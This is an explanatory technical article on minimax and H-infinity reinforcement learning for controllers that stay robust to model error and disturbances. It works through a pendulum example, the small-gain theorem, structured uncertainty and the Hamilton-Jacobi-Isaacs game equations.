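# Minimax and H-infinity reinforcement learning for robustness to model error and disturbances

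## Feedback control, reinforcement learning and wrong models

Minimax, or H-infinity, reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training controllers that keep working when the model used in training is wrong or when outside forces disturb the system. The designer trains two policies against each other. The controller learns to keep the system on target, while the disturber learns to apply the most damaging disturbances it can find, with a penalty for the energy they use. The idea comes from H-infinity control, which control theorists began developing around 1980, and researchers first applied it to reinforcement learning in 2000.

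Controllers need robustness because engineers usually train them in a simulator, which never matches the real system exactly. Learning by trial and error on the real system would take many trials, and some of them would damage equipment. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real systems, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well the same policy performs on each. It argues that removing the reality gap entirely is impossible but also unnecessary, since a policy that tolerates the differences can still transfer.

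### States, costs and value functions

The state of a controlled system is the set of numbers that captures everything about its present that matters for its future. The control input, called an action in reinforcement learning, is the quantity that the controller chooses at each moment. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state, or in continuous time the state's rate of change, from the current state and input. A policy is a rule that chooses the input based on the state, which creates a feedback loop. If the system drifts, the input changes in response, whereas a sequence of inputs computed in advance would stay the same.

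*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two fields model dynamics differently. Reinforcement learning models the next state as a sample from a probability distribution that depends on the current state and action. Control theory models it as a deterministic function of the current state and input, plus a term for outside disturbances. The second form suits minimax and H-infinity reinforcement learning better because the disturbance is a separate term that a second policy can supply.

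The two fields also score performance differently, but only in sign. Control engineers assign a cost to each moment, zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and minimise the total, while reinforcement learning assigns a reward r and maximises the total. The two problems are the same when r equals minus the cost. The convention matters mainly for reading the literature, because the controller minimises cost in a control paper but maximises reward in a reinforcement-learning paper, and the disturber does the opposite in each.

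The value function V(s) is the total reward that a policy can expect from state s onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + β r₁ + β² r₂ + … ]

The discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. Control theorists use the negative of the value and call it the cost-to-go. The Bellman equation is the consistency condition that the value of a state must equal, on average, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

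A learning algorithm does not have V, so it keeps an estimate, the critic, and tests the estimate against the Bellman equation after every step. The mismatch is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + β V(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. A positive δ means that the step went better than the critic predicted, and the algorithm raises its estimate for s. Actor-critic methods hold the policy in a second set of parameters, the actor, and shift it towards actions that the critic rates highly.

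In continuous time, a time constant τ replaces β, and a reward t seconds from now has weight e^(−t/τ). Differentiating the value function along a trajectory then gives dV/dt = V/τ − r, so the error becomes δ = r − V/τ + dV/dt. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, 2000) bases its method on this continuous form.

### A pendulum held upright

Their test system serves as the running example here. A mass m sits at the end of a rod of length l, and a motor at the pivot applies a torque u. With θ the angle from the upright position, the motion follows

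m l² θ″ = m g l sin θ − μ θ′ + u

The left side is the moment of inertia times the angular acceleration. The right side contains the torques from gravity, which pulls the pendulum away from upright more strongly as it leans, from friction with coefficient μ, and from the motor. Morimoto and Doya set l = 1 m, g = 9.8 m/s², m = 1 kg and μ = 0.01. The state x consists of the angle and the angular velocity.

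Close to the top, sin θ is nearly θ (at 11 degrees the error is under one percent), and the equation becomes linear: x′ = A x + B u. The matrix A has the rows (0, 1) and (g/l, −μ/(m l²)), and B is the column (0, 1/(m l²)). With the numbers put in,

θ″ = 9.8 θ − 0.01 θ′ + u

Without any torque, a small lean doubles roughly every 0.22 seconds. The mass drops out of the gravity term, since gravity pulls proportionally harder on a heavier pendulum, but it stays in the motor term. If the model has the wrong mass, it is therefore mostly wrong about how much a given torque accelerates the pendulum.

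### The linear-quadratic regulator

For linear dynamics and quadratic costs the best policy has an exact formula, the linear-quadratic regulator or LQR. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposes it as the baseline for comparing learning methods with control theory, as the simplest class of problems that is not trivial. The cost to minimise is the integral over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the designer picks the matrix Q to penalise deviations and R to penalise effort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Quadratic Regulator Regions* (2020) gives the solution in its standard form. The optimal input is u = −Kx with K = R⁻¹BᵀP, and the matrix P solves the algebraic Riccati equation

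AᵀP + PA − PBR⁻¹BᵀP + Q = 0

The lowest achievable cost from a starting state x₀ is x₀ᵀPx₀, so P is the value function in matrix form with the sign reversed. The Riccati equation is the continuous-time Bellman condition with the best input substituted. Q is the running cost, AᵀP + PA is the change in future cost when the system runs without control, and the negative term is the net reduction in cost from control.

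Take the linearised pendulum with the cost θ² + θ′² + u². Solving the Riccati equation gives

u = −19.65 θ − 6.34 θ′

The motor pushes back about twice as hard as gravity pulls, and the pendulum settles upright without swinging. The optimal controller also stabilizes the system here, and Vernade and colleagues show why in discrete time. Along the optimal trajectory, the cost-to-go falls at each step by exactly the cost incurred at that step, so the system cannot diverge.

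*A homotopic approach to policy gradients for linear quadratic regulators* (2021) points out that the optimal policy for a discounted LQR problem may not even stabilise the system. On the linearised pendulum, if the discount's time constant is below about 0.16 seconds, the discount shrinks faster than the squared lean grows. The discounted cost of falling over is then finite, so an optimal policy can let the pendulum fall.

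### Optimal on the model, fragile on the system

If the controller above is used on a 3 kg pendulum, gravity exerts a torque of 29.4 θ, the motor supplies only 19.65 θ, and the pendulum falls. The heaviest pendulum it can balance is about 2 kg. This limit reflects a general property of LQR. When the whole state is available, the loop stays stable if its gain changes by any factor above one half, which the course page *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* presents as one of the method's attractions. Doubling the mass halves the effect of each unit of torque, which brings the loop to that limit. The margin is generous, but it is a by-product of the quadratic cost, and nobody chose it to match the range of masses the pendulum will carry.

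Designing a controller for random noise does not make it more tolerant of model error. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* notes that noise in the LQR problem raises the lowest achievable cost without changing how the controller should act. An engineer who assumes large, independent random disturbances therefore gets the same gains as one who assumes none.

Model error behaves differently from such noise. If we ignore friction, the 1 kg model's prediction error on the 3 kg pendulum is equivalent to an extra torque of minus two thirds of the motor's torque. This extra torque always opposes the controller and grows when the controller pushes harder, so it doesn't average out. Morimoto and Doya said they left the standard approach because the disturbance due to a modelling error can be strongly correlated, so the usual Gaussian assumption may fail. Aljalbout and colleagues similarly criticise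 current robot simulators, which either ignore variations in ground friction and loose debris or replace them with simplified Gaussian noise, and so lose the correlations in space and time that real surfaces have.

Feedback can amplify the effects of model error. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that errors in mass, inertia and friction alter the robot's accelerations, and in closed loop an early mistake takes the robot into states outside its training data, where its next action is even worse.

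Training can also fail because it searches for high reward on the model, and some of that reward may exist only because the model is wrong. *RENEW* (2026) calls this model exploitation, which it defines as a policy finding transitions that a learned model misestimates and collecting returns that do not carry over to the true environment. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that the failures can be catastrophic. Aljalbout and colleagues write that handwritten simulators have the same weakness, and the causes they list include corner cases peculiar to one simulator.

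*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that even when a model has low prediction error, the policy that performs better in the model can perform worse in reality. Such exploitation does not always occur. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that has to swing itself up, over three training seeds with ten test episodes each, and found only small differences. The paper attributes this to the method predicting only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. The result covers one task and does not show what happens to a policy that cannot replan.

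### How control theory met the problem

The pendulum's LQR controller reads both the angle and the angular velocity. Many real controllers have only noisy measurements of part of the state. The standard optimal design then adds a Kalman filter, which uses the model to estimate the full state from the measurements, and feeds the estimate to the LQR gains. This combination is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. By the late 1970s engineers knew that LQR had guaranteed stability margins, but not whether LQG did. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG has no guaranteed margins.

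The proof is a single counterexample, a system with two states. Suppose that the real input acts with k times its assumed strength, while the filter still assumes k = 1. Stability requires at least that

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < k < 1 + 1/(df)

where f grows with the weight on state errors and d with the assumed strength of the noise driving the system. As d and f increase, both limits close in on 1, and an arbitrarily small error in the input strength makes the optimal controller unstable. Awkwardly, engineers of the time often raised those two settings in the hope of making a design less sensitive.

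Doyle's example applies directly to reinforcement learning. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) treated LQG as a partially observed reinforcement-learning problem whose reward is minus the quadratic cost. On a sampled version of Doyle's system, the exact optimal controller tolerates gain factors only between 0.9802 and 1.0007, so a rise of less than a tenth of a percent destabilises it. They then used gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points to search for a policy with four free parameters. The best policy had a quadratic cost 8.3 percent above the optimum and tolerated factors from 0.9633 to 1.0109, which is hardly better.

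For speed they calculated the rewards and gradients exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs. Sampling error therefore cannot explain the fragility. It comes from the objective, and a better optimiser would only have moved the policy closer to the even more fragile optimum. (Their own remedy was to apply random perturbations at the system's input during training, with the size of the perturbation as a dial between performance and robustness.)

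Control theorists responded by changing the objective. Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, traces the start of H-infinity optimisation to George Zames's 1979 conference paper. In the journal version, *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, Zames (1981) objected that the quadratic methods minimise the response to one disturbance whose spectrum or statistics are known, whereas in many practical problems the designer knows only that the disturbance belongs to some set. His example was audio equipment, where the signal may be any of a range of narrow-band tones between 20 and 20,000 hertz, rather than one wide-band signal over that range. He similarly described uncertainty about the system as a ball of possible systems around a nominal one.

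A designer who knows only the set of possible disturbances, and not their probabilities, cannot average over them. The natural alternative is to limit the largest amplification that any disturbance in the set can achieve, which the H-infinity norm measures. Kwakernaak describes this as a game in which the designer looks for the controller that best protects against the worst disturbance nature can produce.

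Morimoto and Doya brought that game into reinforcement learning because learning without a model was too slow for real machines, and learning with a wrong model could be worse than having no model at all. They trained a second policy, the disturber, to play nature's part, and a critic to estimate the value of the game between the disturber and the controller. In simulation, the resulting controller swung up a pendulum with three times the mass and thirty times the friction of the one in training, which their standard reinforcement-learning controller could not do.

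## The H-infinity norm and model error treated as a disturbance

In Morimoto and Doya's method, the controller trains on a pendulum whose mass matches the model while a disturber pushes on it. The trained controller also copes when the pendulum's mass differs from the model's. A theorem about feedback loops that George Zames proved in 1966 connects robustness to disturbances with robustness to model error. The theorem uses a measure of how strongly a loop amplifies disturbances.

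### Energy, gain and frequency

The energy of a signal is the integral of its square over time, summed over the components if it has several. It is finite for a knock that fades but infinite for a push that never stops. The notation ‖w‖ denotes the square root of the energy of a signal w.

Suppose a controlled system starts at rest on its target and a disturbance w acts on it. The error output z contains the quantities the designer wants to keep small, usually weighted state deviations and weighted control effort. For the pendulum with the cost θ² + θ′² + u², z consists of θ, θ′ and u, so its energy equals the cost. The L2 gain of the loop is the largest value of ‖z‖/‖w‖ over all disturbances of finite energy.

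For a stable linear system, the frequency response gives this gain. A sinusoidal disturbance eventually produces a sinusoidal z at the same frequency ω but with a different amplitude. If there are several inputs, the amplification also depends on how the disturbance spreads over them, and the largest singular value σ_max of the frequency-response matrix M(jω) gives the amplification in the worst direction. The H-infinity norm is its peak:

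‖M‖∞ = the largest σ_max(M(jω)) over all frequencies ω

*Essentials of Robust Control*, lecture slides from Louisiana State University, proves that the peak gain over all frequencies equals the L2 gain. A signal's energy is the sum of its energy at each frequency, and the system amplifies no frequency by more than the peak gain, so the ratio of output to input L2 norm cannot exceed the peak gain. A long enough burst at the peak frequency brings the ratio arbitrarily close to the peak gain.

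For the pendulum under the LQR controller from the previous section, with w as an extra torque, z has 0.61 times the amplitude of w at 10 radians per second. The ratio rises as the frequency falls and peaks at 1.997 for a steady push, which is the H-infinity norm. A steady push is the worst case because it makes the pendulum lean, so the motor has to counter gravity as well as the push.

The worst direction matters in one of the LSU examples, where a force acts on each of two masses connected by springs and dampers. The most damaging input is sinusoidal at 0.848 radians per second, with most of the force on one mass and a smaller, slightly delayed force on the other. It makes the positions oscillate with 11.47 times the amplitude of the forces.

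Testing a list of frequencies can miss the peak. In another example from the slides, a grid of 200 frequencies gives 32.9, while the true norm is 50.25. The slides also give a method that needs no grid. To test whether the norm is below a candidate value γ, it checks whether a matrix built from the system and γ has a purely imaginary eigenvalue. It then uses bisection to close in on the norm. An engineer who measures a real machine's gain one sinusoid at a time can also miss a narrow peak, and has no such check.

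### The average response and the worst response

The H2 norm uses the same frequency response but averages over it:

‖M‖₂² = (1/2π) ∫ (sum of the squared singular values of M(jω)) dω

If w is white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies, ‖M‖₂² is the mean square of z. It is also the total energy of z after a unit impulse at each input in turn. LQR minimises ‖M‖₂. For the pendulum, ‖M‖₂² is about 6.3, the lower-right entry of the Riccati matrix P.

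The H-infinity and H2 norms can differ greatly. For a lightly damped oscillator x″ + 2ζx′ + x = w, the H-infinity norm is about 1/(2ζ) and the H2 norm is 1/(2√ζ), so at ζ = 0.01 they are 50 and 5. Reducing ζ by a further factor of 100 multiplies the H-infinity norm by 100 but the H2 norm by only 10. White noise has little of its power in the narrow band around the resonance, so the peak affects the H2 norm much less.

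Model error can put all of its power at the frequency where the system's gain peaks. The error depends on the system's motion, so if the system starts to oscillate at its resonance, the error oscillates at that frequency too. A designer who worries about model error therefore needs the peak gain, which the H-infinity norm measures, rather than the average gain.

### From a gain bound to a stable loop

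The argument that extends protection against disturbances to protection against model error goes as follows:

1. Write the difference between the model and the real system as a block Δ, which takes in the error output z and produces a disturbance w. The real system is then the model with Δ connected from z back to w.
2. On the model, the controller keeps the L2 gain from w to z at or below γ, the attenuation level.
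3. Δ is stable and has a gain below 1/γ.
4. By the small-gain theorem, the real closed loop is stable.

Morimoto and Doya rest their method on this statement, and the next section shows how to find a controller that meets a given γ.

The theorem itself takes a few lines of algebra. Let δ be the gain of Δ, and let d be an outside disturbance acting on the real system in addition to the model error, so that w = Δz + d. Then

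‖z‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ ≤ γ(‖Δz‖ + ‖d‖) ≤ γδ‖z‖ + γ‖d‖

Moving the term with ‖z‖ to the left gives (1 − γδ)‖z‖ ≤ γ‖d‖. Since γδ is below 1, we can divide:

‖z‖ ≤ γ/(1 − γδ) · ‖d‖

A disturbance of finite energy therefore produces an error of finite energy. Intuitively, each trip round the loop shrinks a signal to at most γδ times its previous size, so it dies out.

We can subtract γδ‖z‖ from both sides only if ‖z‖ is finite, which is what we wanted to prove. We therefore count energy only up to some time T, so that every term is finite. The resulting bound does not depend on T, so it still holds as T grows. If the pendulum starts with a lean, the right side gains a fixed amount and the rest of the argument is unchanged. Finite energy in z forces the whole state to settle only if every growing motion shows up in z.

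The small-gain theorem also holds for nonlinear systems, as Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese note in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, since its algebra does not assume linearity. It does require a measure of gain under which the gain of two systems in series is at most the product of their gains. *On MIMO Stability Analysis Methods Applied to Inverter-Based Resources* (2025) points out that a norm used in the literature on power-grid inverters lacks this property, so stability results based on that norm do not follow from the standard theorem.

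The inequality ‖z‖ ≤ γ‖w‖ holds for every w of finite energy, whatever its source, so it covers the effects of wrong parameters as well as outside disturbances. The effect of a wrong mass is correlated with the controller's own torque, which undermines an average over independent noise but not a bound over all signals. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021), which studies controllers that learn while they run, also uses the theorem to recommend making the closed-loop gain small for robustness.

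If the designer knows only the size of Δ, no condition weaker than this bound on the H-infinity norm of M can guarantee stability. NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a workshop lecture, proves the converse for linear systems by constructing a stable Δ with a gain below 1/γ that destabilises the loop whenever the norm of M exceeds γ. With one input and one output, this Δ consists of a scaling and a delay, chosen so that a sinusoid at a frequency where the amplification exceeds γ returns from its trip round the loop with the same size and phase, and so persists forever. The lecture recommends running this worst Δ in detailed nonlinear simulations to see what the failure would look like. *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps* (2017) calls the converse crucial for any robust control theory that models uncertainty as an unknown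 feedback system with a bound on its L2 gain.

### The pendulum with the wrong mass

Neglect friction and let the true mass be m instead of 1 kg. The model with a disturbance and the real pendulum follow

θ″ = 9.8 θ + u + w  and  θ″ = 9.8 θ + u/m

The two agree if w = (1/m − 1)u. So Δ simply multiplies the control input by a constant. With unit weight on control effort, u is itself a component of z, and the gain of Δ is |1/m − 1|. For γ = 2 the theorem requires

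|1/m − 1| < 1/2, which means 2/3 < m < 2

Any controller that meets γ = 2 therefore balances every pendulum between 2/3 kg and 2 kg, at least for small leans, where the linear equation holds.

The LQR controller qualifies, since its gain is 1.997. We already know that it drops pendulums heavier than about 2 kg, so the upper limit is almost exact for this controller. The reason, given in *Localization Phenomena in Large-Scale Networked Systems* (2024), is that a constant Δ is enough to destabilise the loop when the gain peaks at zero frequency. The lower limit is far too cautious, because a lighter pendulum only increases the motor's effect, and LQR tolerates any such increase. The theorem depends only on the size of Δ, so it treats −1/2 and +1/2 alike.

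For a 3 kg pendulum, Δ has a gain of 2/3, so the designer would have to ask for a γ below 1.5.

A stable system can still perform poorly. On a 1.5 kg pendulum, Δ has a gain of 1/3, and the bound on the response to outside disturbances rises from 2 to 2/(1 − 2/3) = 6. This bound is nearly tight, since the LQR controller reaches 5.96 under a steady disturbance. At 1.9 kg the theorem still guarantees stability, but the bound is 38, too large to be of much practical use.

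### What the error output must contain

The mass calculation worked because z contained the control effort. With a weight R on u², z contains √R·u. Δ has to undo the scaling, and the condition becomes

|1/m − 1| < √R/γ

If the designer lowers R, the weight on control effort, but keeps γ the same, the range of masses that the theorem covers shrinks. With no weight on effort, Δ would have to reconstruct u from the state, so its gain would depend on the controller and the theorem would give no range that the designer could state in advance. The penalty on effort therefore saves energy and also provides robustness to errors in how strongly the input acts.

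Values of γ therefore mean little without their weights. Morimoto and Doya used γ = 2 with R = 1 for the linear pendulum and γ = 0.22 with R = 0.04 for the swing-up task. The second γ is about nine times smaller, but the requirement is less than twice as strict, because √R/γ only rises from 0.5 to 0.91. The same arithmetic gives masses from 0.52 to 11 kg, which includes the 3 kg pendulum in their test. However, the swing-up task is nonlinear, and they didn't measure the trained controller's gain, so the calculation makes their result plausible but doesn't prove it.

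Other errors enter through other components of z. Suppose the mass is right but the rod has length l instead of 1 m. Then

w = 9.8(1/l − 1)θ + (1/l² − 1)u

and the gain of Δ is the square root of the sum of the two squared coefficients. At γ = 2 with unit weights, the theorem covers lengths only within about 5 percent of 1 m, although it lets the mass double. Gravity's large coefficient makes the difference, as a small error in length changes the pull on a leaning pendulum by much more than a unit of z. A designer who expects uncertain lengths could put more weight on θ, and with the same γ the controller would then have to meet a harder demand.

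### Errors with dynamics of their own

A wrong mass is a fixed number, but the theorem allows Δ to be any stable system, including one with memory. Dahleh and colleagues list neglected high-frequency dynamics, delays, sensor and actuator dynamics, and small nonlinearities alongside wrong parameters. They write such errors in several ways. An additive error adds a term WΔ to the model's response, and a multiplicative error multiplies the response by 1 + WΔ, where the weight W sets how large the error can be at each frequency. With a stable Δ, neither form can shift the model's unstable motions or add new ones. The pendulum with the wrong rod length falls at a different rate from the model, so its error needs a feedback form, in which Δ connects the system's motion back to its input, as in the calculation above.

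A slow motor shows why the weight W is useful. Suppose the real torque follows the command with a lag of T seconds. The motor follows slow commands almost exactly but barely responds to very fast ones, so the error approaches 100 percent at high frequencies, however short the lag is. Even a lag of a millisecond therefore violates the plain condition that Δ has a gain below 1/2. But the pendulum barely responds to fast torques, and the loop-gain argument for linear systems applies at each frequency separately, so it is enough for the gain of the loop times the gain of Δ to stay below 1 at every frequency. By this test, the LQR controller tolerates lags up to about 0.32 seconds, which is also where the loop actually becomes unstable.

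Engineers build the same knowledge into the design by choosing a W that is small at low frequencies, where models are usually accurate, and larger at high ones. The NASA lecture works through a first-order system whose model error is 10 percent at low frequencies and grows at frequencies above 2 radians per second. A slow controller with a bandwidth of 6 radians per second tolerates 3.3 times the assumed error. A controller with five times the bandwidth acts at frequencies where the model is poor. A Δ of 0.70 times the allowed size makes it oscillate at 199 radians per second, even though its phase margin of 76 degrees looks good by classical standards.

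### Structured uncertainty

Dahleh and colleagues warn, however, that if only a few parameters are uncertain, a set containing every stable Δ up to a certain size includes far more systems than could occur. The controller then has to guard against implausible systems of arbitrarily high order.

Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, reviewed methods that keep more of what the engineer knows. They describe the uncertainty as several separate blocks at different places in the system, together with variations in real-valued parameters. The central quantity is the structured singular value μ. At each frequency,

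μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest permitted Δ that makes I − MΔ singular)

If I − MΔ is singular, a signal can persist in the loop without any external input. If Δ can be any matrix, μ equals the largest singular value of M, and the stability condition reduces to the small-gain theorem. Allowing fewer kinds of Δ can lower μ but never raise it, so the margin either grows or stays the same.

How much it grows depends on the system. NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025) analyses a plant with two inputs, in which the second input also strongly affects the first output. An arbitrary error matrix Δ of size 0.196 can destabilise the loop. When the errors in the two inputs do not mix, the loop stays stable for practically any positive change of gain in either channel. The destabilising matrix lets the first input affect the second output, which cannot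 happen in the model. The lecture leaves the engineer to decide whether this is physically possible. *Structured Uncertainties* (Recht, 2026) gives a more extreme matrix, for which the tolerable error falls from 2 to 0.004 once the channels may mix.

Accounting for structure does not always make a design look better. In another NASA example, a plant has a lightly damped vibration at 13 radians per second, and its frequency and damping are each uncertain by 20 percent. One controller responds little at high frequencies, and μ-analysis shows that it tolerates errors of about 63 percent. A second controller cancels the vibration with a filter tuned to exactly 13 radians per second. It has the larger phase margin, 65 degrees compared with 55, but errors of only 3.7 percent can destabilise it.

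According to *smart bench*, a page from the French aerospace research agency ONERA, computing μ exactly is NP-hard in general, so engineers calculate upper and lower bounds. One upper bound comes from rescaling the signals between M and Δ. If the errors in two channels are independent, rescaling each channel separately leaves Δ unchanged but changes the norm of M. The smallest norm over all such rescalings is an upper bound on μ.

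The game that Morimoto and Doya brought into reinforcement learning has no such structure. Their disturber can apply any disturbance whose effect outweighs the penalty on its energy, including disturbances that no error in the model's mass or length could produce, so the game enforces the unstructured bound.

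## The min-max value function and its equations

The small-gain theorem requires a controller that keeps the L2 gain from w to z at or below γ. To find one, Morimoto and Doya follow control theory in turning the bound into a game, whose value function is defined under the worst disturbance.

### From a gain bound to a game

Squaring the bound and moving everything to one side gives a condition on a single number. For a system that starts at rest,

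J = ∫ (zᵀz − γ²wᵀw) dt ≤ 0 for every disturbance w

where the integral runs from the start onwards. The controller wants J to be small, so it minimises. The disturber tries to break the bound, so it maximises. It earns the energy of the error output and pays γ² for each unit of energy it spends. With γ = 2, a push on the pendulum that uses one unit of energy profits the disturber only if it adds more than four units to the energy of z.

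Starting from an arbitrary state x₀ instead of rest, the min-max value function is

V(x₀) = min over u, max over w of ∫ (zᵀz − γ²wᵀw) dt

V is never negative because the disturber can always choose zero disturbance, which makes J equal to the energy of z. V is zero at the rest state if some controller meets the bound.

Control theorists call this the soft-constrained game because it penalizes the disturbance's energy instead of capping it. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies a discrete-time system subject to random noise and an adversarial disturbance whose average power has a hard limit. It solves this problem as a series of soft-constrained games. If the worst disturbance at some γ uses less power than the limit allows, the method lowers γ, which weakens the penalty, and otherwise it raises γ. Bisection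 finds the γ at which the worst disturbance's power equals the limit. A designer who picks γ directly therefore also implicitly sets how strong the disturbances will be.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

The value function satisfies a consistency condition like the Bellman equation, with a second player in it. Over a short time h, the game pays out (zᵀz − γ²wᵀw)h and the state moves from x to x + x′h. If both players choose well, the value of the present state equals this payout plus the value of the next state:

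V(x) = min over u, max over w of [ (zᵀz − γ²wᵀw)h + V(x + x′h) ]

To first order in h, V(x + x′h) is V(x) + ∇Vᵀx′h, where ∇V is the gradient of V. Subtracting V(x) from both sides and dividing by h leaves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs or HJI equation:

0 = min over u, max over w of [ zᵀz − γ²wᵀw + ∇Vᵀx′ ]

The expression in brackets is the Hamiltonian. (Discounting adds a term in V/τ. The discounted game still has a unique saddle solution, according to *Optimal H∞ control based on stable manifold of discounted Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation* (2024), but the bound then applies to discounted energies.)

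For many mechanical systems the players' best choices have a closed form. Suppose the dynamics are affine in both inputs, meaning that u and w enter linearly even if the state does not, and that effort has a quadratic cost:

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u + k(x)w, zᵀz = q(x) + uᵀRu

The Hamiltonian is then a quadratic in u that curves upwards plus a quadratic in w that curves downwards. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

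u* = −½ R⁻¹ gᵀ∇V and w* = (1/(2γ²)) kᵀ∇V

The gradient of V points in the direction in which V increases fastest. The controller pushes the state against the gradient and the disturber pushes it along the gradient, each less strongly when its own effort is penalized more heavily. Both policies can be computed directly from V, g and k, without searching over actions. If a motor has a torque limit, the formula for u* may not apply, because the minimum of the quadratic may lie beyond that limit.

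Putting u* and w* back into the Hamiltonian removes the minimum and the maximum:

0 = q + ∇Vᵀf − ¼ ∇Vᵀ g R⁻¹ gᵀ∇V + (1/(4γ²)) ∇Vᵀ k kᵀ∇V

The last term is the disturber's contribution. It vanishes as γ goes to infinity, and *State-dependent Riccati equation feedback stabilization for nonlinear PDEs* (2021) notes that this recovers the ordinary optimal control equation.

The equation is nonlinear in V, and *A Novel Policy Iteration Algorithm for Nonlinear Continuous-Time H∞ Control Problem* (2024) notes that it is usually intractable to solve in closed form. V may also have kinks, where it has no gradient. In a swing-up task, for example, a kink can occur at states where swinging left and swinging right are equally good. *Remarks regarding the gap between continuous, Lipschitz, and differentiable storage functions* explains that for such a V the corresponding inequality must be interpreted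 in a generalised sense. A smooth function approximator will round off the kink, so its gradient there may be wrong, and so may both policies, which depend on that gradient.

### Why a solution guarantees the bound

So far the argument runs from the bound to the equation. The useful direction for a designer is the reverse one, that a solution of the equation yields a controller that meets the bound. van der Schaft (1992), in *L2-Gain Analysis of Nonlinear Systems and Nonlinear State Feedback H∞ Control*, proves it by completing squares. (His V is half the one used here.)

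Take a V that solves the HJI equation, and let the players do anything at all. Along the resulting motion, V changes at the rate

dV/dt = −zᵀz + γ²wᵀw + (u − u*)ᵀR(u − u*) − γ²‖w − w*‖²

This is an identity. The first square is the controller's penalty for departing from u*, and the second is what the disturber loses by departing from w*. If the controller plays u*, the first square disappears. The second only helps, so dropping it gives the dissipation inequality

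dV/dt ≤ γ²wᵀw − zᵀz

Integrating up to any time T gives

∫ zᵀz dt ≤ γ² ∫ wᵀw dt + V(x₀) − V(x(T))

If the system starts at rest, V(x₀) is zero. Because V(x(T)) is never negative, the energy of z is then at most γ² times the energy of w. If the system starts from any other state, the bound includes the added term V(x₀).

In this argument, V behaves like stored energy. The disturbance adds at most γ²wᵀw per second, the error output removes zᵀz, and the energy left is the damage the disturbance can still do. The proof also works if the right side of the HJI equation is negative instead of zero, so a learned V doesn't have to solve the equation exactly. It has to be nonnegative, zero at rest, and keep the right side at or below zero at every state. This is hard to check for a neural network, but because the condition is on V itself, checking it doesn't require finding the worst disturbance by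 simulation.

van der Schaft also relates the nonlinear problem to its linearisation. Roughly, if the linearised problem has a solution for some γ, the nonlinear one has a solution in a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. In the other direction, a smooth controller that meets γ on the full system also meets it on the linearised one. The linearised pendulum thus gives a floor for how small γ can be in the swing-up task, though it gives no assurance that a controller can reach that floor far from upright.

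### Who moves first

The min-max order means the controller commits to its policy first and the disturber then chooses with full knowledge of it. A guarantee needs this order because the bound must hold for every w, including one that happens to exploit this particular controller, as a model error might.

With the order reversed, the controller would know the disturber's policy before choosing its own. That can only help it, so the max-min value is never above the min-max value. The difference can be large, for example when the disturber can reverse the sign of the motor. A controller that knows the sign can always push the right way, but one that has to commit first can do no better than leave the motor off, since any push might go the wrong way.

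The two orders give the same result when a saddle point exists, that is, a pair of policies with

J(u*, w) ≤ J(u*, w*) ≤ J(u, w*)

for all other u and w. *Ternary Policy Iteration Algorithm for Nonlinear Robust Control* (2020) gives a necessary condition due to Isaacs, which is that min-max and max-min of the Hamiltonian agree at every state. For dynamics affine in both inputs the condition holds automatically. The Hamiltonian is a sum of a part that contains only u and a part that contains only w, so each player's best choice is the same whatever the other does at that moment. In the example of the reversed motor, the Hamiltonian contains the product of u and w, and the condition fails.

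The right-hand inequality can fail over an infinite horizon if policies are unrestricted. Suppose the disturber always follows w* = (1/(2γ²))kᵀ∇V and the controller lets the pendulum fall. As the linearised pendulum's state diverges, w* grows with it, and the penalty on the disturbance's energy exceeds the error cost. J then falls towards minus infinity, below the saddle-point value, even though the controller has failed to balance the pendulum. Wu, Zhu and Su (2026), in *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games*, therefore define the saddle point over admissible policies only. The left-hand inequality, which provides the robustness guarantee, doesn't need this restriction because the dissipation inequality holds for any w. But an algorithm that trains the controller against a fixed disturber and scores it by J alone could in principle learn to let the pendulum fall.

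### The critical attenuation level

Without a penalty on the disturbance's energy, the game would have no finite value, because the disturber could raise the energy of the error z without limit by increasing the disturbance w. In a linear system starting from rest, doubling w doubles z and so quadruples its energy. The penalty γ²wᵀw also quadruples, so doubling w multiplies J by exactly four, whether J is positive or negative.

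Against a linear controller, the worst J from rest is therefore either zero or infinite. If every nonzero disturbance makes J negative, the disturber does best to do nothing. If some disturbance makes J positive, scaling it up increases J without bound. The critical attenuation level γ* separates the two cases. For γ above γ*, some controller makes J negative for every nonzero disturbance. Below γ*, no controller does, and the value is infinite. Morimoto and Doya mention that no suitable policies exist if the designer chooses too small a γ.

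In continuous time, the term −γ²wᵀw makes the Hamiltonian concave in w for any positive γ, so the formula for w* exists even when the game has no finite value. The only sign of the failure is that the HJI equation has no nonnegative solution V.

In discrete time, Lee and colleagues show that a controller with a finite worst-case cost exists if and only if their Riccati equation has a solution P between 0 and γ²I. At each step, the objective subtracts a penalty of γ²wᵀw for the disturbance w. Because w adds directly to the next state in their system, it also increases the future cost by wᵀPw plus a term linear in w. If P exceeds γ² in any direction, this increase outgrows the penalty, and larger disturbances in that direction can raise the objective without limit.

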